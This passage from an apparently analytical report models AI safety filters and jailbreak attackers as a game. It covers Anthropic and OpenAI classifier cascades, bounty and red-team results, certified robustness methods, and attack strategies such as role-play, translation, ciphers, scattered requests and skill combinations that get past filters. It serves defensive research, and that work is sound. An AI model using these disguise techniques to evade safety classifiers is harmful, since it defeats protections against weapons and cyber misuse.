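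Anthropic says that a bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak before the release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after the release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Whether such a claim is right depends on what counts as a jailbreak, and few public claims use anything like the six-of-eight standard. Anthropic has since drafted a framework for grading jailbreaks by severity.

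A jailbreak technique also led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model until 1 July. Anthropic restored it with a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure measures performance against one known attack, which may not predict performance against the next, just as the best response to an opponent's last move in matching pennies may not win the next round.

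In August Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, cutting blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company also sets different boundaries for different users. In September it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

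OpenAI also uses a cascade, but Perez and Sharma point out that the first stage in its earlier systems looked for sensitive topics, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an answer midway. Other systems scan certain conversations in real time or look for suspicious patterns across several conversations. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this inconveniences benign users, and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

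OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of the system card, human experts at the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before the launch. Some took only hours to find. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. The contrast with Anthropic's bounty results may have more to do with the attackers than with the filters, since the institute's testers are specialists and cybersecurity is a different domain from weapons.

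Some recent jailbreak results reflect the model rather than its filter. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes this to better training of the model. The main jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise leave out the production classifiers. OpenAI also warns there that attackers designed its fixed test prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models are bound to look worse. Tests in which attackers adapt over several turns are more informative, and Astra also beat its predecessors in those.

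SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates the two layers more clearly. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every version with production safeguards refused all of these requests. An early version without the biology classifiers refused only 2.1 per cent, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with those classifiers off. But the benchmark is a fixed set of requests, so a perfect score on it does not show how the filter would fare against people trying to get around it.

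The AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) to measure what the models can do, so the results don't show how the filters work or how well they withstand attack.

### What an equilibrium would look like in the data

A low rate of successful attacks is not a sign of equilibrium. A filter that blocks everything would pass every red-teaming exercise, and a filter in equilibrium can still have a high risk. What matters is whether either side could do better by changing alone. For a filter A facing an attack Q, we can measure this by the gap

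(highest error that any permitted attack causes to A) − (lowest error that any available filter has against Q).

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and Q are in equilibrium. In the uniform example, benign requests lie between 0 and 4, harmful ones lie between 3 and 7, and ε = 1/2. If the filter's boundary is at 5, the best attack causes an error of 5/16. If the attacker shifts both kinds half a unit towards each other, benign requests lie between 0.5 and 4.5 and harmful ones between 2.5 and 6.5, and the best filter has an error of 1/4. The gap is therefore 5/16 − 1/4 = 1/16. The designer can close it by moving the boundary down to 4.5, where no permitted attack causes an error above 1/4.

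For a real filter, an experimenter could estimate the first term by keeping the filter fixed and letting people attack it, and the second by keeping the attacks fixed and training new filters against them. Red-teamers may miss the best attack, which would make the first estimate too low, and training may miss the best filter, which would make the second too high. Sampling error aside, the measured gap can therefore be smaller than the true gap but not larger. Such tests can show that a system is out of equilibrium, but not that it is in one.

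The published results show that both filter designers and attackers could have done better. When Anthropic compared filters on the same recorded attacks and at the same refusal rate, the combination of probe and classifier let fewer attacks through than the classifier alone. Against the first cascade, the experts outside the bounty programme did better than the bounty hunters, so the bounty hunters were not using the best attack.

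A change of filter isn't always evidence of disequilibrium, because the game also changes. A more capable model makes a missed harmful request more damaging, and linear probes gave the designer options that the 2025 system lacked. When Anthropic loosened its biology filter, it may have changed its view of how much harm a false alarm does, or found a better boundary without changing that view. In either case, each filter could have been right for the game at the time.

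Fable 5's return in July is harder to explain this way, because the model was the same and the mix of users and the seriousness of errors probably didn't change much in a few weeks. An attacker found a better attack against a fixed filter, and the designer then found a better filter against that attack, neither of which would have been possible in an equilibrium.

This back-and-forth is not yet evidence that the equilibrium must be mixed. In matching pennies, defending against one move always leaves a player open to the other, whereas a filter can often block a new attack and still block the old ones by enlarging its block region, although it may then refuse more benign requests. A developer can check which is happening by retrying old attacks on each new system. OpenAI does this, and reports that GPT-6 Astra holds up against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*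 (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were less resistant to jailbreaks at first, and that OpenAI then adjusted their refusal boundaries. But that decline appeared in newly trained models, and nothing suggests that a defence against some other attack caused it.

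## Can rewording a harmful request be described as a bounded move?

In experiments on images, researchers usually define the attacker's budget, ε, as the most that any pixel may change. Text has no agreed equivalent. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) call it an open problem to define a neighbourhood of a text that is both meaningful and practical to compute with. A useful distance would place a harmful request near the disguised versions that attackers send and far from harmless requests. Researchers would also need a way to measure the budget.

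### Counting edits

The simplest distance between two texts is the smallest number of words that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Replacing "open" with "closed" in "The shop is open today" reverses the meaning in one edit. The French translation, "Le magasin est ouvert aujourd'hui", keeps the meaning but is five edits away, because every word is different.

A ball large enough to contain the translation also contains every text of five words or fewer, since five edits can turn the original into any of them. The same happens with a request of any length. If the budget covers a full translation, the attacker can turn any two requests of that length into the same text, so the filter can do no better than block them all or allow them all.

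A small edit budget covers misspellings, synonyms and a few added words. It excludes translation, role-play and hypothetical scenarios, which attackers also use, and it still includes the reversed sentence. Edits are easy to count, but counting them doesn't give us a value for ε, because an attacker can always make more.

Texts an odd number of edits apart have no midpoint, but if ε is a whole number, the attacker can still change any two texts up to 2ε edits apart into the same text. With ε = 2, for example, two texts three edits apart can both become a text that is two edits from one and one edit from the other. The pairing formula for the lowest adversarial risk therefore still holds.

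### What certified text filters guarantee

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same verdict to every text within a stated distance of a given text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) produces such certificates for edit distance. It makes many copies of a text, randomly deletes most of the words in each, classifies the copies and takes the most common verdict.

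Suppose the method deletes each word with probability 0.9 and an attacker replaces six words. The method deletes all six replacements from a copy with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and that copy then looks just like a copy of the original. The attacker can therefore change the verdict on at most 47 per cent of copies, so a verdict that was unanimous on the original keeps its majority. With seven replacements, the probability falls to 0.48 and the majority is no longer guaranteed.

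This calculation roughly matches the results for a spam filter. On emails averaging 228 words, the mean certified distance was about 6 words with a deletion rate of around 90 per cent, and about 12 words with a rate tuned to each email's length. Accuracy fell slightly, from 98.0 per cent to 97.7 and 96.9 per cent respectively. Each email required 5,000 runs of the classifier, which together took two to four seconds. Because the method uses random samples, each certificate holds with 95 per cent confidence.

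For the median email, the tuned version certified a region of more than 10⁷² texts. But a region with a radius of a dozen words does not include a translation of the email or a version placed inside a long story. To certify a text against the replacement of every word, this method would have to leave more than half of the copies blank.

The guarantees were much weaker on a harder task, predicting the star rating of Yelp reviews that averaged 134 words. The mean certified distance was at most about one word, partly because Huang and colleagues assign misclassified texts a distance of zero. Accuracy fell from 69 to 57 per cent.

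A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict is stable. If the filter misclassifies a request, the certificate guarantees the same wrong verdict for all its neighbours. If changing one word makes a harmful request harmless, a filter that classifies both versions correctly cannot have a certificate covering even one edit for either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

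Other recent certificates have similar limits. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words, replaces them with similar ones and takes a vote, which protects against changes to a few words. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* applies voting to both text classification and the safety of a model's answers, again within a fixed distance. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also guarantees safety only within a defined budget, and reports that stronger theoretical guarantees came with lower practical usefulness.

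A filter can be certified without using a distance. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) turns a general-purpose language model into a filter by writing instructions for it. The method tests many candidate instructions and keeps those whose rate of missed attacks is provably below a chosen limit. It then picks the one of these that lets through the most benign requests.

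The proof is statistical. If a filter blocks all of 300 randomly sampled attacks, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of attacks of that kind. If the designer tries ten candidates, one may do well by luck, so the method applies a stricter standard to each, and blocking all 300 then shows only that a filter misses no more than about 1.75 per cent. The guarantee can cover translations and role-play if the sample contains them. But it limits the average miss rate over one distribution of attacks, while adversarial risk depends on the worst attack the budget permits, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who switches to a different disguise.

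### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a multilingual model may well place the sentence about the shop close to its French translation. But the model may also place that sentence close to the one saying the shop is closed, since the two share a topic and nearly all their words.

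*NLP Verification* (2024) calls this kind of problem the embedding gap. One of its examples is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. Engineers can prove that a classifier recognises every embedding in a region around such questions as asking this. But the region may also contain embeddings of sentences that don't ask this, and the classifier is then guaranteed to mislabel them. Nobody can check by listing the sentences in the region, because embeddings can't be turned back into text.

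Kezins and colleagues tried to certify filters this way. They trained three filters for toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each one and drew boxes around the internal representations that the texts produced just before the final classification.

The last step of each filter is a weighted sum, so its lowest score in a box is easy to calculate. For each coordinate, we take whichever end of the range makes the sum smaller. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the ranges are 1 to 3 and 0 to 1, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. If the lowest score is above the filter's threshold, the filter provably blocks everything in the box.

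All three filters failed this test, but the failure is weak evidence about disguises. Some of the toxic texts that defined the boxes already scored far below the threshold, in some cases as low as 0.002, and any box around such a text must fail. The corners of a box also combine extreme values from different texts, and these combinations may not match any text. The boxes also left out a lot of toxic text. For the Llama filter, a single box contained only 23 per cent of the toxic examples set aside for testing.

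Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic representations and calculated that the filter would block 90 per cent of the distribution for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100 per cent, but the filter then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts instead of 6. These figures are averages, and an attacker would look for the part of the distribution that the filter misses. The certificates also cover only the final step of each filter, so they don't establish how far a rewording can move a text's representation.

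Measuring distance with the filter's own representations creates a further difficulty. In the game, the attacker's permitted moves are fixed before the designer chooses a block region, but retraining the filter would change which moves are permitted. A designer could even halve every distance without changing any verdict, by halving all the numbers in the representation and doubling the final weights. Measuring distance with a separate embedding model that the designer can't alter would avoid this.

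With such a model, we could measure how far known disguises move a request and take the largest distance as ε. This would probably be an underestimate, because attackers look for disguises that differ from the known ones, and a single new technique can exceed the limit. If disguises instead arrived at random, the next one would have only a 1 in 1,001 chance of moving a request farther than the previous 1,000 did.

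### Same meaning to the model

We could instead permit any rewording that the target model interprets as the same request. This is closest to how attackers choose disguises, since a disguise the model can't decode gets them no useful answer. It permits the French translation if the model can interpret French, and excludes changing "open" to "closed".

Under this rule, rewording leaves what a request asks for unchanged but can remove clues about who is asking. Suppose 100 people ask the same question, 90 for harmless reasons and 10 for harmful ones. If those 10 use distinctive wording, a filter can block them and allow the rest. Once they copy the others' wording, the filter's best choice is to allow all 100 requests, which produces 10 errors.

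This overlap doesn't arise for a question that nobody asks for a harmless reason. A filter that understood text as well as the model does could block every version of the question without refusing anyone else. When a disguised version gets past a real filter, that is because the filter can't recognise it, not because the rewording made the request benign.

This rule doesn't supply a value for ε either. Sameness of meaning is a matter of degree, and a long series of rewordings can end far from the original request even if each step changes almost nothing. The permitted moves also depend on the model. A new model may easily decode a cipher that its predecessor couldn't, so upgrading the model can add permitted moves even if attackers learn nothing new.

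A pure equilibrium exists under any of these definitions if there are two verdicts, texts have limited length, and the list of moves is fixed in advance. But without knowing the list, nobody can calculate the equilibrium or certify that a filter has reached it. In the example with benign requests between 0 and 4 and harmful ones between 3 and 7, the lowest adversarial risk with equal weights is (1 + 2ε)/8 for ε up to 1.5. If we know only that ε is between 0 and 1.5, this risk could be anything from 1/8 to 1/2. The best filter may also depend on ε, since the best boundary is at 3 − ε if harmful requests have even slightly more weight than benign ones.

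### What a disguise costs the attacker

Some disguises serve the attacker better than others, but a fixed list of permitted disguises treats them all as equally good. Perez and Sharma describe attacks that scatter the pieces of a request through a longer text, and others that make the model answer in coded language. The model then has to decode the request or encode the answer while also working on the problem.

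To measure the effect, they gave Claude Opus 4 the science questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. It answered 74.2 per cent correctly when the questions were undisguised, but only 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25 per cent right. The model kept about 15 per cent of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

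The size of the loss depends on the disguise. Perez and Sharma expect attackers to find disguises that cause smaller losses, and newer models may also handle the same disguises better. Still, the results fit a penalty that varies from one disguise to another better than they fit a hard limit within which rewording carries no penalty.

Such a penalty can remove the pure equilibrium, much as those of Pinot and colleagues do. Suppose ten harmful requests can each use either a plain wording or a disguise. Four benign requests use the plain wording, ten happen to use the same text as the disguise, and all of them keep their wording. Blocking a benign request adds 1 to the loss, as does answering a plainly worded harmful request. Answering a disguised harmful request adds 0.5.

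| Filter | Cost of blocked benign requests | Harm from answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows both wordings | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Blocks only the plain wording | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Blocks only the disguise | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Blocks both | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Blocks the plain wording half the time | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The best deterministic filter has a total of 9, while the randomised one has 7. Once the filter blocks the plain wording half the time, the attacker does equally well with either wording, so blocking the plain wording more often would burden benign users without reducing the harm. An attacker who moves first can force a total of 7 by sending four harmful requests in the plain wording and six in the disguised wording, so these two strategies form a mixed equilibrium.

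The pure equilibrium returns if harm is all or nothing. Anthropic's red-teaming set the pass mark at half of an unguarded model's score. Under that rule, each disguise either preserves enough of the answer to pass or doesn't, and those that pass form a list of permitted moves. Testers could estimate parts of this list by measuring how much detail survives each known disguise.

### Combining disguises against a limited defence

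*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* does not use distance. The attacker starts with an intent i, which occurs with probability p(i), and hides it with one of N combinations of skills such as role-play, metaphor or translation into a rare language. The defender divides a total effort c among pairs of an intent and a combination. If defense does not transfer between combinations, the probability of catching a pair equals the effort assigned to it, up to a maximum of 1.

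If c is no greater than N, the attacker's probability of success at equilibrium is

1 − (c/N) · max p(i),

where max p(i) is the probability of the most common intent. For each intent, the attacker can pick the combination with the weakest defence, so the defender gains nothing by protecting some combinations better than others. Raising the detection rate for one intent by a given amount costs the same whichever intent it is, so the whole budget goes to the most common one. The attacker, for its part, uses all the combinations equally often.

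Suppose there are three intents with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ten skills, and a budget of 5. If the attacker uses one skill at a time, N = 10. The defender catches half of the attempts with the most common intent and none of the others, so the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. N grows quickly if the attacker combines skills. The last column of the table multiplies the probability of success by the usefulness of the answer, assuming each skill preserves 90 per cent of that usefulness.

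| Skills combined | Combinations, N | Probability of success | Success × usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.944 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.979 | 0.714 |

With this loss of usefulness, the attacker does best with two skills. The paper proves that some finite number of skills is always best if usefulness falls towards zero as more are added.

The defender in this game in effect randomises, because a detection rate of one half means that the same disguise sometimes gets through and sometimes doesn't. If each unit of effort had to catch one intent-skill pair with certainty, a budget of 5 could never cover all ten skills for any intent, and the attacker would always succeed. Choosing at random which five skills to cover for the most common intent lowers the attacker's success rate to 0.75. The budget limits which filters the defender can use, and it rules out the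 filter that blocks everything the others block. The game also has no benign requests, so the budget has to represent the harm from false alarms as well as limits on computing power and training data.

The formula assumes that work on one combination gives no protection against another. If effort against any skill instead protected equally against all of them, the defender in the example could cover all three intents with three units of effort, and the attacker would never succeed. Even weak transfer helps the defender a lot. If each unit of effort gives a tenth of its protection to every other combination, the attacker's success is 0.525 with one skill and 0.7 with two, and it approaches 0.75 rather than 1 as N grows.

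The paper also analyses a version with limited transfer that caps the total protection any one combination can receive. The cap is meant to exclude a single defence that covers everything. But it doesn't limit how many combinations one defence can help with, so a defence that works against all of them remains possible.

In the paper's experiments, attacks succeeded more often as more skills became available, as the no-transfer formula predicts, but less often than it predicts. The attacks used ten skills against four older language models, with another model acting as the filter. On GPT-3.5, the share of attempts that passed the filter and got a helpful answer rose from 20 per cent with two skills available to 31 per cent with five and 45 per cent with ten. Combining skills in pairs raised it to 50 per cent. The scores weighted every intent equally, and with as few as ten equally likely intents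 the formula predicts that at least 90 per cent of attacks succeed. The highest rate with single skills on any of the four models was 52 per cent. Some of the shortfall must come from unhelpful answers that passed the filter, which counted as failures. The rest suggests that the defences worked against many intents and disguises at once.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that training against one disguise can help against another. Perez and Sharma used a classifier trained to judge requests as their exchange classifier, without special retraining. They found that scattered requests often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it tended to reassemble the pieces in ways that looked like the ciphers the classifier had learned to block. The training did not transfer completely, since red-teamers still found a universal jailbreak for that system.

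The paper suggests another way to remove the attacker's advantage. The defender can fake a weak point by accepting some disguised requests and giving harmless, uninformative answers. If the attacker takes these for real successes and keeps using that disguise, the defender needs to guard only one combination for each intent. In the example, three units of effort would again be enough. This fails if the attacker can tell a useless answer from a useful one, which is probably easier for an expert than for a novice.

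Replacing ε with c, N and a set of transfer rates doesn't make the game easy to calibrate. New skills keep appearing, so N is as hard to know as the longest possible move. Transfer is easier to study, because a developer can train a filter against some disguises and test it on others left out of training.

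## Do attackers and filters have the payoffs that the model assumes?

In the game of Pydi and Jog, the attacker gains exactly what the designer loses, and the loss is a weighted count of errors on harmful and harmless requests. Most people who attack a real filter want answers to their own harmful requests and gain nothing from false alarms. Some answers are also more harmful than others, and one attacker may need many answers. Only some of these differences eliminate the pure equilibrium.

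### Benign requests that stay where they are

In the uniform example, benign requests lie between 0 and 4, harmful ones lie between 3 and 7, both kinds have equal weight, and ε = 1/2. The lowest adversarial risk is 1/4 when the attacker can move both kinds. If the attacker can move only the harmful ones, a filter with its boundary t between 2.5 and 4 blocks the benign requests above t, a share of (4 − t)/4, and misses the harmful requests below t + 1/2, a share of (t − 2.5)/4. These shares add up to 3/8 for every such t, and the risk is half their sum, 3/16.

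An attacker who moves first can force the same risk by shifting every harmful request down by 1/2. Harmful and harmless requests are then equally common between 2.5 and 4, and that range contains 3/8 of each kind, so every filter has a risk of at least 3/16. This shift and any filter boundary from 2.5 to 4 form a pure equilibrium.

This holds beyond the example, because the proof of Theorem 8 still works if each kind of request has its own budget. If the budget for benign requests is zero, their capacity is the probability p0(A), which meets the 2-alternating condition with equality.

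The only change to the pairing formula for equal weights is that a benign and a harmful request must now be at most ε apart, instead of 2ε, because the attacker has to move the harmful one the whole way to make them identical. In Euclidean space, a one-sided attacker therefore needs twice the budget to do the same damage. In the example, a budget of 1 lets the attacker move harmful requests to between 2 and 6, and the lowest risk is again 1/4. This version of the formula doesn't need midpoints, so it also holds for edit distance.

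A designer who assumes a two-sided attacker may pick the wrong filter. A boundary at 4.5 is optimal in the two-sided game, but its risk against a one-sided attacker is 1/4, even though a risk of 3/16 is achievable.

Benign users may also move in a way that helps the designer, for example by rewording a question after a refusal to make its purpose clearer. This behaviour is closer to strategic classification, which studies people who change how they present themselves to get a favourable verdict. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) models everyone as wanting the same verdict, whether or not they deserve it. If every sender in the uniform example can move down by 1/2 to get past the filter, a boundary at 3 works like a boundary at 3.5 with no movement, and the error is only 1/8. This assumes benign users are as willing to reword as attackers are. Many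 probably give up after a refusal, so the realistic error is between 1/8 and 3/16.

### False alarms that nobody gains from

Let H be the weighted harm that gets past the filter and F the weighted cost of blocked benign requests. The designer wants to minimize H + F, while an attacker who doesn't care about false alarms wants to maximize H, so their payoffs don't add up to zero.

However, when benign requests don't move, F depends only on the filter's block region, so adding F to the attacker's payoff doesn't change which attack is best against a given filter. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game in which the attacker maximises H + F. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* proves this for its own model and calls the two games best-response equivalent.

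The same paper notes that the defender's payoff is the same in every equilibrium but the attacker's may not be. The one-sided uniform example shows how different the attacker's can be:

| Boundary | Benign requests blocked | Harmful requests allowed | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/16 |
| 3.25 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| 4 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/16 |

All three filters are in equilibrium with the half-unit shift. The designer is indifferent between them, but an attacker would much prefer the last.

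The equivalence fails if attackers can influence false alarms. For example, an attacker could plant suspicious text in web pages so that a filter blocks anyone who asks a model to summarise those pages. If the attacker's aim is to disrupt the service, the original two-sided model describes the situation better.

Attackers and developers may also value the same answer differently. If the developer's loss is always the same multiple of the attacker's gain, we can rescale the attacker's payoff to make the game zero-sum again. The multiple can vary between requests, as long as attackers choose a disguise for each request separately and the disguise doesn't affect the harm. The best disguise is then the one most likely to get through, whatever the answer is worth to the attacker.

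Penalties for failed attempts are different because they can deter attackers. Suppose a developer closes the account of anyone who sends a harmful request that the filter blocks, and an account is worth as much to the attacker as an answer. An attack is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one half. If the filter blocks an ambiguous text slightly more than half the time, attackers who know this stay away, and the developer has about half as many false alarms as it would by always blocking the text. This depends on the developer committing to the odds in advance, because it would be tempted to stop blocking once the attackers had gone.

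Geary and Gouk call a similar effect deterrence. In their model a favourable verdict is worth 2 more than an unfavourable one, so a person will alter their data to pass a single classifier even if doing so reduces their payoff by 1.5. If the system tosses a coin to choose between two classifiers and the alteration fools only one of them, the expected gain from altering the data is only 1, so the person leaves it unchanged. The coin toss also deters people who deserve the favourable verdict but can get it only by altering their data. It therefore helps only if it deters more undeserving people than deserving ones, after allowing for any difference in robustness between the classifiers.

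In Geary and Gouk's experiments on three datasets, choosing at random between two decision trees worked better than the best single tree when the penalty for altering data was intermediate, and adding more trees made little further difference. Some of the gain may come from the limited set of trees available, since a single tree may be unable to combine two others.

### Rare requests and expensive mistakes

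Harmful requests are a tiny share of traffic, and missing one may be far worse than refusing a student's homework question. The weight ratio T covers both facts. If p is the share of requests that are harmful,

T = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, T is about 10, and the best boundary in the one-sided uniform example is 4. If a miss is a million times as bad, T is about 0.1, and the best boundary is 2.5. The pure equilibrium exists in both cases because Theorem 8 holds for every T. People disagree about how bad a miss would be, and the theorem doesn't determine that.

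*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* has the same product of rarity and penalty in its false-alarm term, and derives how attackers use it. Where the defender raises the alarm only some of the time, the attacker imitates normal users, choosing each kind of behaviour in fixed proportion to how common it is among them. The proportion is just high enough to make the defender indifferent between raising the alarm and not. In the uniform example with T = 1, the shifted harmful requests do this between 2.5 and 4, where they are exactly as dense as benign ones. With T = 10, the filter should block a text only if harmful requests there are more than ten times as dense as benign ones, after each kind is scaled to a total of 1. This lets attackers hide a great deal of harm in a small part of normal traffic.

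A model with a single ratio can still give different weights to errors of the same kind. If one harmful request is three times as damaging as another that is equally common, we can count it three times in p1, giving the two 3/4 and 1/4 of their combined weight. We can weight false alarms in the same way. The payoff is still a weighted count of errors, and the game still has a pure equilibrium.

### Harm that depends on the disguise

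This reweighting requires the harm to depend only on what the attacker originally wanted. As the previous section showed, some disguises also make the model's answers worse. In that case, the filter may do better by randomising.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* works out what happens when attacks have different rewards. The attacker receives the reward even if the defender detects the attack, but detection subtracts a fixed penalty from the attacker's payoff and adds the same amount to the defender's. In an invented example, the penalty is 4 and there are three attacks. Seventy per cent of benign users behave in a way that looks like the mild attack, 20 per cent like the moderate one and 10 per cent like the severe one. The defender would lose 8 by flagging all benign users.

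| Attack | Reward | Chance of detection | Reward minus expected penalty | How often the attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Moderate | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 40% |
| Severe | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 20% |

The attacker is indifferent between the three attacks. The defender is indifferent about flagging the moderate and severe attacks, because the expected gain from detection equals the loss from false alarms. The defender would lose by flagging the mild attack. If the defender always flagged severe attacks and nothing else, the attacker would switch to moderate ones.

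The defender can produce these odds with thresholds on the reward. With probability 1/4 it flags everything worth at least 2, with probability 1/4 it flags only attacks worth 3, and the rest of the time it flags nothing. The paper proves that a defender in this game never needs anything more complex than a random choice among such thresholds. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also arrives at a random choice among threshold classifiers, and finds that this family is simple enough to make learning easier than in ordinary classification.

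These payoffs suit filters that detect an attack after it has done some damage. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis* gives fake news and malicious apps as examples, and says that spam filtering doesn't fit, because a spammer gains nothing from an email the user never sees. A safety filter that stops an answer is like a spam filter. If the three attacks earn their rewards only when they get through, the attacker is indifferent among them when the filter blocks them with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 2/3. These probabilities differ from those under the model's payoffs, but the filter still blocks the more damaging attacks more often.

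How much randomising helps depends on the case. In the penalised game of Pinot and colleagues, for example, the improvement can vary with the starting classifier and the distributions.

The system's reply can be graded as well as the harm. In *Safety Game*, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) let a system choose among several candidate replies, including a safe refusal, each scored for helpfulness and risk. The system doesn't know whether the user will misuse the reply, so it gives each reply with a probability chosen to maximize expected helpfulness while keeping the overall risk below a cap.

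Suppose a partial answer has helpfulness 0.5 and risk 0.1, a full answer has helpfulness 1 and risk 0.4, a refusal scores zero on both, and average risk is capped at 0.25. The best single reply is the partial answer. Tossing a coin between the partial and full answers raises expected helpfulness to 0.75 and just meets the cap. As with a cap on refusals, the cap itself is the reason to randomise, even without an attacker. Using the same safety scores, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's method recovered 81 more responses that humans had judged safe than the best fixed threshold did. However, a cap on average risk allows some individual replies whose risk is well above it.

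### One strategy for every request

The most important assumption is that the attacker chooses a disguise for each request separately. Perez and Sharma designed their filters mainly against universal jailbreaks, which reuse one strategy throughout a domain. They argue that a non-expert trying to make something like a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to most of a long series of questions, and a reliable method because they couldn't check the answers themselves.

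The two kinds of attacker produce different risks:

- separate choices: the average over requests of (the worst error that any disguise causes on that request)
- one strategy: the worst, over strategies, of (the average error that the strategy causes across requests).

An attacker who chooses a strategy separately for each request does at least as well as one who uses the best single strategy for all requests, because the first attacker could choose that same strategy every time. Choosing separately often works better, since the strategy that works best overall may fail on particular requests.

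A constructed example shows how this affects the equilibrium. Strategy 1 hides requests that would do 2 units of harm in region a, where blocking would cause 1 unit of harm through false alarms. Strategy 2 hides different requests, which would do 1 unit of harm, in region b, where blocking would cause 5 units. The filter recognises and blocks any request sent with the wrong strategy. Blocking b would always do more harm than it prevents, so the designer only has to decide whether to block a.

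If the attacker can use both strategies at once, blocking a gives a loss of 2 (1 from false alarms and 1 from the requests in b), while allowing a gives a loss of 3. The designer therefore does best by blocking a, and the attacker can't do better than using both strategies, so these choices form a pure equilibrium.

If the attacker has to pick one strategy, the losses are:

| Filter | Attacker uses strategy 1 | Attacker uses strategy 2 | Worst case |
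|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Allows a | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Blocks a half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first two rows are matching pennies with different payoffs. The attacker can make the designer lose 2, whichever filter the designer commits to. Blocking *a* with probability 1/2 reduces the loss to 1.5. An attacker who moves first and picks each strategy with probability 1/2 can force a loss of 1.5, so these mixed strategies are an equilibrium. It is the only one, and the randomisation gap is 0.5.

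The designer here can choose any block region, there are only two verdicts, and the attacker can move without penalty, so none of the earlier reasons for randomising applies. Letting attackers split between the two strategies doesn't restore the pure equilibrium either, because a deterministic filter still loses 2 if they all choose the strategy that defeats it.

The threshold argument of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues fails because it relies on one disguise being the worst for every threshold version at once. That is true for a single request, but not for a strategy that has to cover many requests. In the example, the threshold versions of the random filter are the filters in the first two rows. Strategy 2 is the worst for one and strategy 1 for the other, so each has a risk of 2. The attacker can't use a different strategy for each version, so the random filter's risk is only 1.5, which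 is below the versions' average of 2. To show that randomising is pointless, the argument needs the random filter's risk to be at least that average.

In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) studied the same kind of attacker with images. Their classifier faces an opponent who must add the same alteration to every picture. The method they start from defends by choosing uniformly at random among all the classifiers trained along the way. Storing them all takes too much memory, so they replace the mixture with a single network trained on all the altered datasets. On CIFAR-10, this network withstood universal alterations better than one trained against separate alterations for each image, which surprisingly had no robustness to them. Pérolat and colleagues partly attribute that failure to the size of the universal alterations, which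 were larger than those normally used in such training.

### Which attackers have to choose

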